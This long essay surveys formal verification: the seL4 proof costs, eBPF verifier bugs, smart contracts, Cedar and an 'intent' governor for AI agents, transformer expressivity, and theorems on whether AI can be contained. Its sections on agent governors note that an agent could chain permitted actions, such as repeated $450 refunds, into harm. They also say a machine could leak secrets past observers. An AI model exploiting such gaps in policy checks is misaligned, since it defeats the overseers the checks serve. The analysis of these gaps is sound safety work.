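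Designing and writing the seL4 kernel, including both specifications, took about 2.5 person-years. The proof took about 20 person-years, with 9 spent on general tools and libraries and 11 on the proof specific to seL4. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It covers 7,500 lines of C, so the 11 person-years work out to about three lines of C per person per working day. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take 6 person-years.

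Checking the C code against the detailed specification uncovered 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16 of them.

Changing a verified program can be expensive too:

| Change to the kernel | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|
| Local optimisation that doesn't affect behaviour | little, roughly in proportion to the change |
| New call that combines existing calls | less than one person-week |
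| Interrupts, address spaces and ARM page tables | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Faster way for programs to reply to messages | about one person-year |

The faster replies changed less than 5% of the code, but they violated invariants that proofs throughout the kernel relied on.

*seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026) states that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into ten equal, independent modules could in theory cut the work to a tenth, but a microkernel's functions depend on one another too much for that.

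Another project, SAFE, set out to design secure hardware and software from scratch. Its members had hoped to verify their operating system as the seL4 team did, but the code was too big and changed too fast for a small team. Instead, they proved things about simplified models of the most important parts and tested larger parts on random inputs, as Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist on the project, explains in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures*. Pierce gave a well-engineered but unverified system 1 point for security and a fully verified operating system 8. He guessed that a finished version of SAFE would score 4.

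### What the seL4 proof assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted that the hardware works, that the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. It originally assumed a correct C compiler as well. On some processors a later tool removes this assumption by proving that the machine code does the same as the C code. The proof that programs can't learn each other's secrets doesn't cover timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

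The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team finished the proof in 2009. Since then, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the start-up code. The same project produced both kinds of code, so careful programming alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The proof also shows that every call to the kernel stops, but not how long each call can take. A separate analysis calculated the longest possible times for an older Arm processor. That analysis went out of date when Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take, and Heiser's group has recently redone it for a RISC-V processor. The proof does not yet cover the kernel version that limits each program's processor time, or versions that run on several processor cores.

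### eBPF: checking every program before it runs

Companies load many small programs into the Linux kernel to filter network traffic, measure performance and enforce security rules. These programs run on eBPF, a simple virtual machine inside the kernel. Spending years on a proof for each program would be impractical, so an automatic checker called the verifier examines each one before the kernel accepts it. The verifier must establish that the program will stop and will use only memory it is allowed to use.

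According to eBPF Docs, the verifier rejected any program that contained a loop until Linux 5.3, so programmers had to have the compiler write out every pass separately. The verifier now accepts loops with a limit, but it follows them pass by pass. A loop of 20 instructions and a few branches that runs 100 times uses up a few thousand of the one million instructions the verifier will process for privileged users. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) reports that unprivileged users can load programs of at most 4,096 instructions.

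This is a form of metering, which matklad recommends, but the verifier counts the steps before the program runs, so an accepted program cannot run out of steps halfway through a task. However, the verifier also rejects some harmless programs. An ordinary loop that runs 20 instructions 100,000 times would need two million steps, twice the limit, though a processor that executes ten billion instructions a second would finish it in 0.2 milliseconds.

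The verifier abstracts the value of each register, a small store for one number, as four ranges and a record of which bits are certainly 0 or 1. If a register's value is between 2 and 6 and its last four bits are 0, 1, unknown and 0, only 4 and 6 are possible, so the verifier can narrow the range to 4–6.

However, the verifier doesn't track how registers relate to one another. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte space. The first block is u bytes long. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it can't go past byte 800. But the verifier records only that the second block's starting point and length are each between 0 and 800. It calculates that the block could reach byte 1,600, so it rejects a safe program.

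One proposed remedy, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), lets users supply a proof. The kernel produces a formula stating that the program reaches this point and breaks the rule. An ordinary program outside the kernel searches for a proof that the formula can't be true, and a small checker inside the kernel checks that proof. For the 800-byte example, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long.

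### Errors in the eBPF checkers

A mistake in a checker can affect every program it examines. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. Some of its algebraic rules were wrong, and it accepted the user's conclusion for some steps without checking. An attacker could have used a forged proof to load an unsafe program. BCF is an addition to the standard verifier, so these bugs don't affect ordinary Linux systems.

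Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement, Keel, and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that it accepts only valid proofs. They gave Keel fuel proportional to the length of its input to guarantee that it stops, and proved that its total time and memory also grow at most linearly with that length. Keel is 1.3 times as fast as the checker it replaces.

The standard verifier has had dangerous errors. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2022. Some kernel functions return a memory address, or 0 if they fail. The verifier normally forbids arithmetic on such a result until the program has tested for 0, but its developers had added a new kind of address without applying this rule to it. A program could copy the result, add 1 to the copy and then test the original. If the original was 0, the verifier concluded that the copy was also 0, although it was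 1. An attacker could exploit this mismatch to read and write kernel memory at will.

Other errors make the verifier too strict. Suppose it has recorded that a register is between 0 and 15, and also that its last four bits are all 1, so the register must be 15. The program now tests whether the register is at most 10. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it treated "yes" as possible and narrowed the range to 0–10. It then used the bits to raise the lower end to 15, which made the range impossible. At that point it discarded everything it had recorded about the register and kept checking a path that the program could never take.

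*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that such contradictions caused trouble for more than three years. In one case, after a restart, the verifier rejected valid networking programs and a whole cluster of computers lost its connections. Researchers had already proved that the verifier's calculations never exclude a value that a register could have, but the proof didn't cover paths that no real value can reach.

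Their solution is to test whether any number fits both the range and the bits. Suppose the range is 5–11 and the bits allow only 4 and 12. The lower end, 5, isn't allowed, and the next allowed number is 12, which is outside the range. The program can therefore never take this path. The test doesn't search through the numbers in between, and it adds about 1.5% to the verifier's work. Vishwanathan and colleagues proved that the step for finding the next number is correct, and it is now part of Linux.

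Few of eBPF's known vulnerabilities involve programs that run endlessly. Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025, mostly from records of bugs that kernel developers had fixed. Only 67 involved excessive repetition or uncontrolled recursion, while 735 involved memory bounds. The first number is low partly because the verifier is there to keep endless loops out. But 520 of the vulnerabilities were in the verifier itself, 222 were in the compiler that turns accepted programs into machine code, and 1,851 were in the parts of the kernel that run the programs and provide services to them.

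Programs that pass the check can also be wrong. *Heimdall* (2026) describes a tool that translates eBPF programs into Rust. Using the AI model Opus 4.6, the tool found nine bugs in real programs that the verifier accepts, and developers have confirmed and fixed eight of them. In one case, a program reported the commands that users typed but didn't fill the whole space reserved for each report. After short commands, the rest of the space contained leftover values that looked like kernel memory addresses. The verifier had checked that the program was allowed to use the space, but not that the program had filled it.

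### Blockchain contracts

A blockchain contract is a program that controls money and runs on many computers, which must all get the same result. A contract that never stopped would block the whole network, so designers must guarantee that every run ends.

Bitcoin attaches to each payment a short program that sets the condition for spending the money. Usually the condition is a valid signature from the new owner. The program is written in a language called Script, which has no loops or backward jumps, so a program can't take more steps than it has instructions.

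Simplicity, a language that Russell O'Connor of Blockstream proposed in 2017, also has no loops or recursion, but it is much more expressive than Script. It can in principle compute any function whose inputs and outputs have a fixed size. A tool can calculate limits on a program's time and memory use from its code. Simplicity also has an exact definition in the proof assistant Rocq, so programmers can prove that a contract does what they intended, though they have to write the proofs themselves. Liquid, a network related to Bitcoin, has supported Simplicity since July 2025.

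Ethereum instead combines a universal language with a charge for each instruction, measured in "gas". An addition costs 3 units, for example. Whoever starts a run sets a limit on the total, and if the gas runs out, the network cancels everything the contract did in that run but keeps the fee. The limit guarantees that the run ends, but not that it completes its task. In 2016 a gambling contract called GovernMental owed its winner about 1,100 ether, Ethereum's currency. Before paying, it had to clear a long list of players, which took more gas than the network then allowed in a single run. Working out the gas cost beforehand, as Simplicity allows, would have revealed the problem.

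Designers can also set the charges wrongly. Later in 2016, attackers slowed Ethereum down by repeating an instruction that cost only 20 units but made every computer on the network fetch data from its disk. The developers then raised the charge to 700 units.

None of these methods makes a contract correct. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's contract paid out a member's money before reducing the member's balance. Paying another contract also runs that contract, so the attacker's contract could request another withdrawal while the balance was still unchanged. With a balance of 100, ten such requests would pay out 1,000. Every request finished running, and the attacker paid the fee for every step. Writing the withdrawal code without loops would not have corrected the order of its steps.

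A Bitcoin script can't call another program, so this attack is impossible there. But in October 2011 the exchange Mt. Gox accidentally sent about 2,600 bitcoins to scripts that nobody can satisfy. The scripts always stop, but they reject every key because they require one whose hash, a kind of fingerprint, is empty, and every real hash is 20 bytes long.

### Cedar: policies that a solver can compare

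Cedar is a language that Amazon designed for authorisation policies, the rules that determine who may do what in an application. A policy permits or forbids an action under certain conditions, for instance "support staff may issue refunds of less than $500". Policies can compare values and check whether somebody belongs to a group, but they have no loops or recursion. An action goes ahead only if some policy permits it and none forbids it.

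Because the language is so limited, a tool can translate a set of policies into a logical formula. Suppose somebody changes the refund policy to "at most $500". To check whether the new version allows any request that the old one refused, the tool uses a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Here the solver finds a refund of exactly $500. If it had established that there was no such request, that would be a proof covering every possible request. No algorithm can make this kind of comparison for all LOOP programs, but in the designers' published tests it typically took well under a second for Cedar.

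To check that Cedar itself works, its developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved, among other things, that a policy forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. The product is a separate Rust program, which they compare with the model on huge numbers of random inputs. In 2024 they reported that they had found 4 bugs through the proofs, all in the tool that checks policies for mistakes, and another 21 through random testing.

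In December 2025 Amazon announced that developers could use Cedar to limit what AI agents can do. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model decides which actions to take. When an agent tries to use a tool, such as a payment service, a gateway checks the request against the policies before passing it on. The agent can be as complex as developers like, because the solver analyses only the policies.

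### Intent-Driven Computing: agents that can only make requests

*Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026) builds a similar separation into a programming language. A program in this language can perform any computation, but it has no instruction that sends an email, reads a file or moves money. It can only request such actions by producing an "intent", a short record with an action, a target and some details. A separate program, the governor, compares each intent with a list of policies and allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. The governor logs each decision, and the system carries out an allowed action only after that.

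McCann starts from Rice's theorem. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever exceed its refund limit, but a simple check can decide whether a particular request for $600 exceeds a limit of $500. This is the same idea as checking a heater's setting regardless of the program that chose it. McCann acknowledges a precedent in the "reference monitor", a 1972 proposal to pass every use of a protected resource through one small checkpoint.

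The main theorems are that no action happens unless the governor has allowed it, that every request leaves a record, and that the governor always reaches a decision. They follow quite directly from the language's definition. Only one of its rules carries out an action, and that rule requires permission first. The governor stops because it evaluates a finite list of policies, each of which is assumed to stop. McCann concedes that this last point is trivial and considers the contribution to be the design of a language that provides no way around the governor. Rocq has checked all 454 theorems in the full development.

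McCann tried the system on a simulated agent that handled 200 refund requests. The agent produced 847 intents, of which the governor allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. Replaying the log with the refund limit raised from $500 to $1,000 showed that the governor would have allowed 89 of the 312 intents it had denied. Each decision took about half a millisecond, most of which went to writing the log. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about how a real agent would behave under such limits.

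The proofs cover the governor's logic, but not the virtual machine, the operating system or the software that connects them. To test the implementation, McCann ran it and the verified logic on more than 70,000 random inputs, and the final versions always agreed. An early comparison revealed a bug that ordinary tests had missed.

The theorems also don't cover whether the policies are good. McCann points out that an agent can carry out a harmful plan if every action in it is allowed. With a limit of $500 per refund, for example, an agent could send the same person twenty refunds of $450, or $9,000 in all. A limit on the total per customer would prevent this, but whoever writes the policy has to anticipate the problem. The agent can also compute forever without requesting anything, since only the governor is guaranteed to stop.

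### How much proof work a restriction saves

A total language would have saved the seL4 team little work. It would have guaranteed that kernel calls stop, which the team proved from the abstract description, but they would still have needed the invariants about memory and data structures.

With eBPF and Cedar, most of the human effort goes into building the checker, which can then check any number of programs. This suits a company with thousands of small programs that all have to meet the same requirement. The requirement is much narrower than seL4's, though. The eBPF verifier checks that a filter stops and uses memory safely, but not that it filters the right traffic. Cedar's solver can answer more varied questions because Cedar policies are so simple, but the language is too limited for writing a kernel.

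A verified kernel can also make the programs that run on it easier to verify. LionsOS, an operating system for devices, runs on seL4 and consists of small parts, most with fewer than 500 lines of code. One of its network drivers has 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Heiser reports that automatic tools look able to verify parts of this size, because seL4 isolates them and each can be checked separately. Programmers can still write the parts in C or Rust.

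AI is also making it easier to prove properties of programs written in universal languages. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with older proof tools and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. At the 2026 seL4 summit, Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds systems on the kernel, argued that AI is rapidly making formal methods accessible to more people. If such tools keep improving, designers will have less reason to restrict a language just to make proofs automatic.

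But the benchmark supplies the statements to prove, and stating what a program should do is a separate job. An automatic prover could have caught the mistake in The DAO's code only if somebody had first told it to prove that members can't withdraw more than their balance.

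## How much computation AI models can express, and what can be proved about them

AI models are a good test of the claim that a general system must be universal, because they handle a wide range of tasks and anyone with a copy of a model can inspect every operation in it. Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position in the text, and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and the positions before it. A formula called softmax turns scores for how relevant each of those positions is into weights that add up to 1. A small network then processes each position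 separately. After the last layer, the transformer uses the numbers at the final position to score every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks a high-scoring one as the next token.

In one pass over a text of 1,000 tokens, the model scores about 500,000 pairs of positions in each layer, whatever the text is about. The number of steps therefore depends only on the length of the text, and the pass always stops. Such a pass could be written in the LOOP language and would satisfy Holzmann's rule on loops.

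### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single pass can solve only problems in a small class called TC⁰. Each of these problems can be solved by a set of circuits, one for each input length, that all have the same depth. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length. The gates are "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

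The proof assumes that the number of bits used for each value inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to values whose bit count grows as any fixed power of the length. Real models easily meet either condition because they round most values to 16 or even 8 bits, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) note in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*.

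TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and dividing long numbers. Most researchers believe that it doesn't include evaluating logical formulas such as "(0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1)", which comes to 1. Chiang notes that a transformer can check whether the brackets in such a formula match, but that if most researchers are right, no transformer can evaluate every formula in one pass. Filler tokens give the network more positions to compute with, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that with enough of them transformers can compute everything in TC⁰. But a reasonable number of fillers only makes the text longer, so transformers still can't compute anything outside TC⁰.

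One pass of a transformer seems unable to do some tasks that a finite-state machine can. Suppose somebody repeatedly swaps five cups on a table, and we want to know their final order. A machine with 120 states, one for each possible order, can follow any number of swaps. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking such rearrangements is as hard as evaluating formulas, so one pass of a transformer probably can't do it for lists of every length. Yet one pass can multiply long numbers, which no finite-state machine can, so the kinds of computation weaker than universal computation can't all be ranked from least to most powerful.

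This limit may not matter much at realistic lengths. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,000 swaps take only ten rounds. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that transformers can simulate any finite-state machine in this way if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the length. They add that such solutions are hard to find by training. All the theorems about what transformers can express prove only that suitable weights exist, not that training will produce them.

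### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, adding each token to the text before making another pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each pass only has to deal with one swap. Writing out intermediate steps like this is called chain of thought. Li and Wang (2025) report in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* that earlier work showed a transformer can solve any problem that is solvable in polynomial time, if the number of written steps may grow as a fixed power of the input's length.

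With no limit on the number of steps, the model can simulate a Turing machine. In Brösamle and Eckstein's version, each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To choose the next step, the transformer needs the symbol on the square the machine is scanning. Attention can supply it by finding the last token that recorded a change to that square. Each pass through the transformer computes one step of the machine and stops, much like McBride's total programs. The unlimited part is the loop that generates one token after another.

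Proofs of universality always let something grow without limit. Jorge Pérez and colleagues gave an early one in 2019. In 2024 Ruizhong Qiu and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute any computable function if the prompt describes it. Li and Wang point out that both proofs need numbers with more digits as inputs get longer. In 2023 Dale Schuurmans instead connected a fixed language model to an external memory. According to *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* (2026), this work showed by experiment that a real model could carry out every step of a universal language, but didn't prove how a transformer does it. A 2024 system by Schuurmans and colleagues keeps the context window, the text that the model can use at once, at a fixed size. The model can add up to two tokens per step, so the text still to be processed can grow.

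Older proofs mostly used "hard" attention, which puts all the weight on the highest score. More recent proofs come closer to real models. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves universality for ordinary softmax attention. The table compares what must grow when a transformer imitates a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s squares of tape.

| Proof | Attention | Context window | What else must change |
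|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Wang | hard | in proportion to s | the encoding of positions |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax | exponentially with t | precision, in proportion to t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, full record | softmax | in proportion to t | layers and width, with log t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | softmax | in proportion to s | layers and width, with log s |

Li and Wang treat the context window as a queue, where each new token pushes out the oldest. If the queue holds 1, 0, 1, 1 and the Turing machine is scanning the first 1, then writing 0 and moving right gives 0, 1, 1, 0, with the next symbol at the front. Moving left takes much longer because nearly the whole queue has to cycle through. A machine that takes a million steps on 1,000 tape squares could need about a billion tokens, with a window of about 1,000. Brösamle and Eckstein's model instead writes a summary from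 time to time and continues from only that summary, which takes about a million tokens with a similar window.

They tested the idea by training small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic search. Models that wrote summaries solved very hard puzzles reliably, while models of the same size that kept the full record failed once it became too long. Making these models larger helped, but going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. The models that did better organised their long searches well, and all of these searches were finite.

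Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single fixed transformer with finite precision is not universal, even if it writes down its steps. For example, the sums 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different answers, but once a sum is long enough, rounding prevents the transformer from distinguishing it from some other sum, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Li and Wang adjust the encoding of positions whenever they lengthen the window, so their transformer is probably not fixed in Qiao and colleagues' sense, and the two results are probably compatible.

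### Real models and their tools

A model in use has a fixed context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are about 10^5,000,000 possible full windows. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, the window determines everything that follows. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that such a model is a finite-state machine. A laptop is one too, so we learn little from this about what the model can do. Companies that run models usually also limit the number of tokens in an answer, which guarantees that every answer ends.

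So language models are evidence against the strict claim that a capable system must be universal. A single pass is enough to recognise an object in a photograph or choose the next word of a translation. Harder problems take more passes, but the model answers after a finite number, so a high enough step limit would change nothing. Running many steps in sequence helps, and LOOP also allows that. Ruthenis and Hassabis could reply that they meant what the design could do with unlimited time and memory, and the proofs support that claim if the window or the precision may grow.

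A model with access to a code interpreter can instead write a short Python program for the cups, and an ordinary computer will follow a million swaps in about a second. Given unlimited time and memory, the model and interpreter together are universal because Python is. Qiao and colleagues prove that, even without Python, an agent can imitate any Turing machine if it combines finite-precision transformers with a memory and simple tools. *Neural Paging* (2026) proves something similar for a model whose external memory grows with the input.

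In practice the interpreter will have a time limit too, so the more important change is for people who inspect the system. A model with an interpreter runs programs that didn't exist when its makers tested it. Inspectors can't work out how long those programs take or what they do from how long a pass through the model takes.

### Checking a network that always stops

One pass of a network without tools seems like an ideal subject for proof because it has no recursion, its loops have fixed limits, and its memory use is easy to calculate. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem, which is to prove that no input in an allowed set makes the network produce an output in an unsafe set.

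For many networks, it is decidable whether any input leads to an unsafe output, even if the inputs can be any real numbers within some range. In a ReLU network, each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If we fix which neurons output 0, the network becomes a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check whether that formula reaches an unsafe output. Checking every combination would settle the question, but a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check.

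Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. If the network can violate the property, a computer can quickly check short evidence of this, but finding that evidence is, in the worst case, as hard as solving any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test networks that shows why. Each network encodes a logic puzzle, which asks for values of 0 or 1 that satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". One neuron can test this condition by computing B − A − C. It outputs 1 if the condition is broken, which happens only when B is 1 and the others are 0, and it outputs 0 otherwise. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons' outputs, so it reaches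 1 only if every condition holds. Two more neurons for each variable detect values between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, and a second output excludes them. Anyone who could always determine whether these outputs are possible could solve every such puzzle, and this kind of puzzle is NP-complete.

These networks have just one layer of hidden neurons, so the difficulty doesn't depend on universality, or even on depth. But not every instance of an NP-complete problem is hard, and four of the competition's 13 tools solved all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

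The best tools for verifying neural networks calculate limits on each neuron's output, and split the problem into cases when those limits are too loose. Suppose x is between −1 and 1, and a network adds the outputs of two neurons. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs 0 otherwise. Each neuron outputs at most 1, so adding their limits gives a limit of 2 for the network. If the tool handles positive and negative x separately, one neuron always outputs 0 in each case, and the limit falls to the correct value, 1. Each additional neuron the tool has to split on can double the number of cases.

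### What current tools can prove

The networks in the 2026 competition had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the questions asked whether a network keeps giving the right answer when one particular input changes slightly. A few of the results show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Question | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Is the advice acceptable over a range of positions and speeds? | 186 of 186 settled |
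| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Does every point in a box around a sentence get the right label? | 1,080 of 1,080 settled |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Does the label survive small changes to an image? | 36 of 45 settled, all by finding a failure |
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million | Does the label survive small changes to a photograph? | 18 of 18 proved |
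| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Does the label survive a change of 1/255 in each colour value? | 123 of 200 proved by the overall winner |

Verification of the collision-avoidance networks has improved. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved every VGG-16 case but struggled with transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so it is harder to bound than a ReLU neuron. The organisers of the transformer test had also removed the cases that a simpler method could prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, but it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition. Almost none of the 200 cases has a known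 failure, so this test can't detect a tool that reports "safe" too often. The competition doesn't yet require proofs that others can check, though its organisers hope to require them eventually.

The sentence classifiers come closest to language, but the proofs don't cover the language model, which makes up most of the system. The language model first turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into points with 30 coordinates. The tools then check whether a small network gives the right label everywhere in the smallest box containing these points. They proved that it does in 418 cases and found a point with the wrong label in 662. Even where the proof succeeds, another rewording could produce a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

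### Language models

The largest downloadable language models have a trillion parameters or more, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than 13 million times as many as the vision transformers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the main methods of formal verification still work only on small networks. It predicts that these methods will eventually be able to prove individual properties of models with billions of parameters. Progress in verifying image classifiers makes this plausible, but the questions about language models are harder than those about image classifiers.

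Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a checker that can only run the model may have to try every prompt, and proposes limiting proofs to sets of prompts with a structure that a tool can exploit. Small changes to a photograph can easily be defined as a range of pixel values, but no similar range contains all the ways to ask for help with a crime.

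When a model writes out intermediate steps, it is also harder to prove things about its final answer, because the proof has to follow thousands of passes, each depending on the tokens chosen before it. Li and Wang's theorem implies that if there is no limit on the number of tokens and the context window grows as a fixed power of the prompt's length, predicting a transformer's answer to even a single prompt can be PSPACE-complete. If the number of tokens is limited, running the model reveals its answer to that prompt only.

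The seL4 team also benefited from having designed the kernel's data structures and knowing why the code should work. Nobody designs the individual weights of a language model, so a verifier has no such explanation to start from. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find one by working out what the parts of a trained network do. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) turns some findings of this kind into proofs that hold for a small range around an input. It applies the method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, and proves limits on attention in the first two of its 12 layers, using five sample inputs. Although GPT-2 is slightly smaller than VGG-16, these proofs do not cover the words it produces.

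## Theorems that say AI cannot be verified, and what they assume

Current tools can't verify a large language model. Several researchers have tried to prove that no tool could ever verify a sufficiently capable AI. Most of their theorems are correct, but each depends on an assumption about what the system can do or what the verifier must achieve, and engineers don't have to accept all of these assumptions.

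### Harm as an undecidable property

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, imagine a machine far more intelligent than any person. It runs a program R on an input D describing the state of the world, and acts on the result. The machine is containable if some procedure can stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. Such a procedure needs a function Harm(R, D) that always correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people.

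No function Harm can always decide whether a given program will harm people. The proof adapts that of Rice's theorem. It uses a program that first runs a Turing machine T, cut off from the outside world, on an input I and then calls a routine that harms people. This program does harm exactly if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

This proof is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input may include anything a universal machine can run, and that its language has an operation that harms people. They think this is unavoidable if the machine is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. For the same reason, they dismiss verifying restricted programs, which they associate with jobs like scheduling trains.

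Universality alone is not enough for this argument. The heater program with a cap of 100 is also universal, yet its limit is easy to prove. The argument works only if the machine will actually perform the harmful operation once the program it is simulating has halted. A designer can prevent this by having every action checked before it happens, as McCann's governor does. Harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid would still get through, but the cause would be an incomplete specification of harm rather than undecidability.

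The same logic would also forbid anyone to verify a program that adds two numbers. A commenter in an online discussion of the argument gave an example much like this one, where M is some Turing machine:

```
add(a, b):
    run M for a steps
    if M has halted:
        return a + b − 1
    otherwise:
        return a + b
```

The program adds correctly for all whole numbers a and b if and only if M never halts, and for some machines nobody can find out whether they ever halt. Calculator makers avoid this problem by writing "return a + b" instead. Restricting the language to LOOP wouldn't rule out the program that depends on M, because its only loop has a fixed limit and LOOP can express it.

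The discussion began with a post that concluded from the theorem that people have to verify an AI as they design and write it, and that trying to verify a huge opaque network afterwards is pointless. The commenter thought this went too far, because a neural network has a regular structure that a verifier can use, unlike an arbitrary program, and because a verifier may answer "don't know" in contrived cases. The competition results for image classifiers partly support the commenter, though the competition's questions were very narrow.

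*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, also argued that the theorem doesn't rule out practical work on safety. Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this, writing that their result excludes a single algorithm that works in all cases, and that approximate methods might make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero.

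The paper illustrates the difficulty with "busy beavers". Among Turing machines with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, a busy beaver is one that leaves the most symbols behind. No algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n, and when the paper appeared, nobody had settled even the five-state case. About 40 machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the case with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed that a machine found in 1989 is a five-state busy beaver. The undecidability of the general problem didn't prevent this, but even for machines with only five states, the proof came 35 years after the machine was found.

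### Traits that depend on how a program works

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) objects that Rice's theorem applies only to what a program computes, whereas people also care how an AI computes it. He defines a trait as any set of Turing machines. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. By Rice's theorem, every semantic trait is undecidable unless all machines have it or none do. Some syntactic traits are decidable, such as having exactly twelve states.

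Fox thinks that intelligence and morality are syntactic because they depend on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year for each reply, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good the replies were. A self-driving bus might have to choose between a cliff and a collision within one second. Containment may also be syntactic, because a machine could reveal a secret to anyone watching its tape by writing the secret there, erasing it and then giving a harmless answer.

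Fox accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues are right that containment is undecidable if it concerns only a machine's outputs. Otherwise he considers the question open, but suspects that containment is still undecidable. He also proves that an undecidable semantic trait remains undecidable if a finite number of exceptional machines are added to it.

He is right that Rice's theorem doesn't cover these traits, but the trick in the strange adding program shows that requiring speed doesn't make safety decidable. Suppose a machine is acceptable if it never gives a harmful answer and always finishes within n³ + 1,000 steps on an input of n symbols. For any machine M, a second machine can run M for n steps, then give a harmful answer if M has halted and a harmless one if it hasn't. The second machine can meet the deadline, so it is acceptable exactly when M never halts, which no algorithm can decide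 for every M.

### Requiring systems to halt

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a "judge" already exists, a function that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. The paper proves that no verifier can decide this for every model, using the same argument as for the halting problem. If such a verifier existed, a model could run it on its own code and do the opposite of what it predicts.

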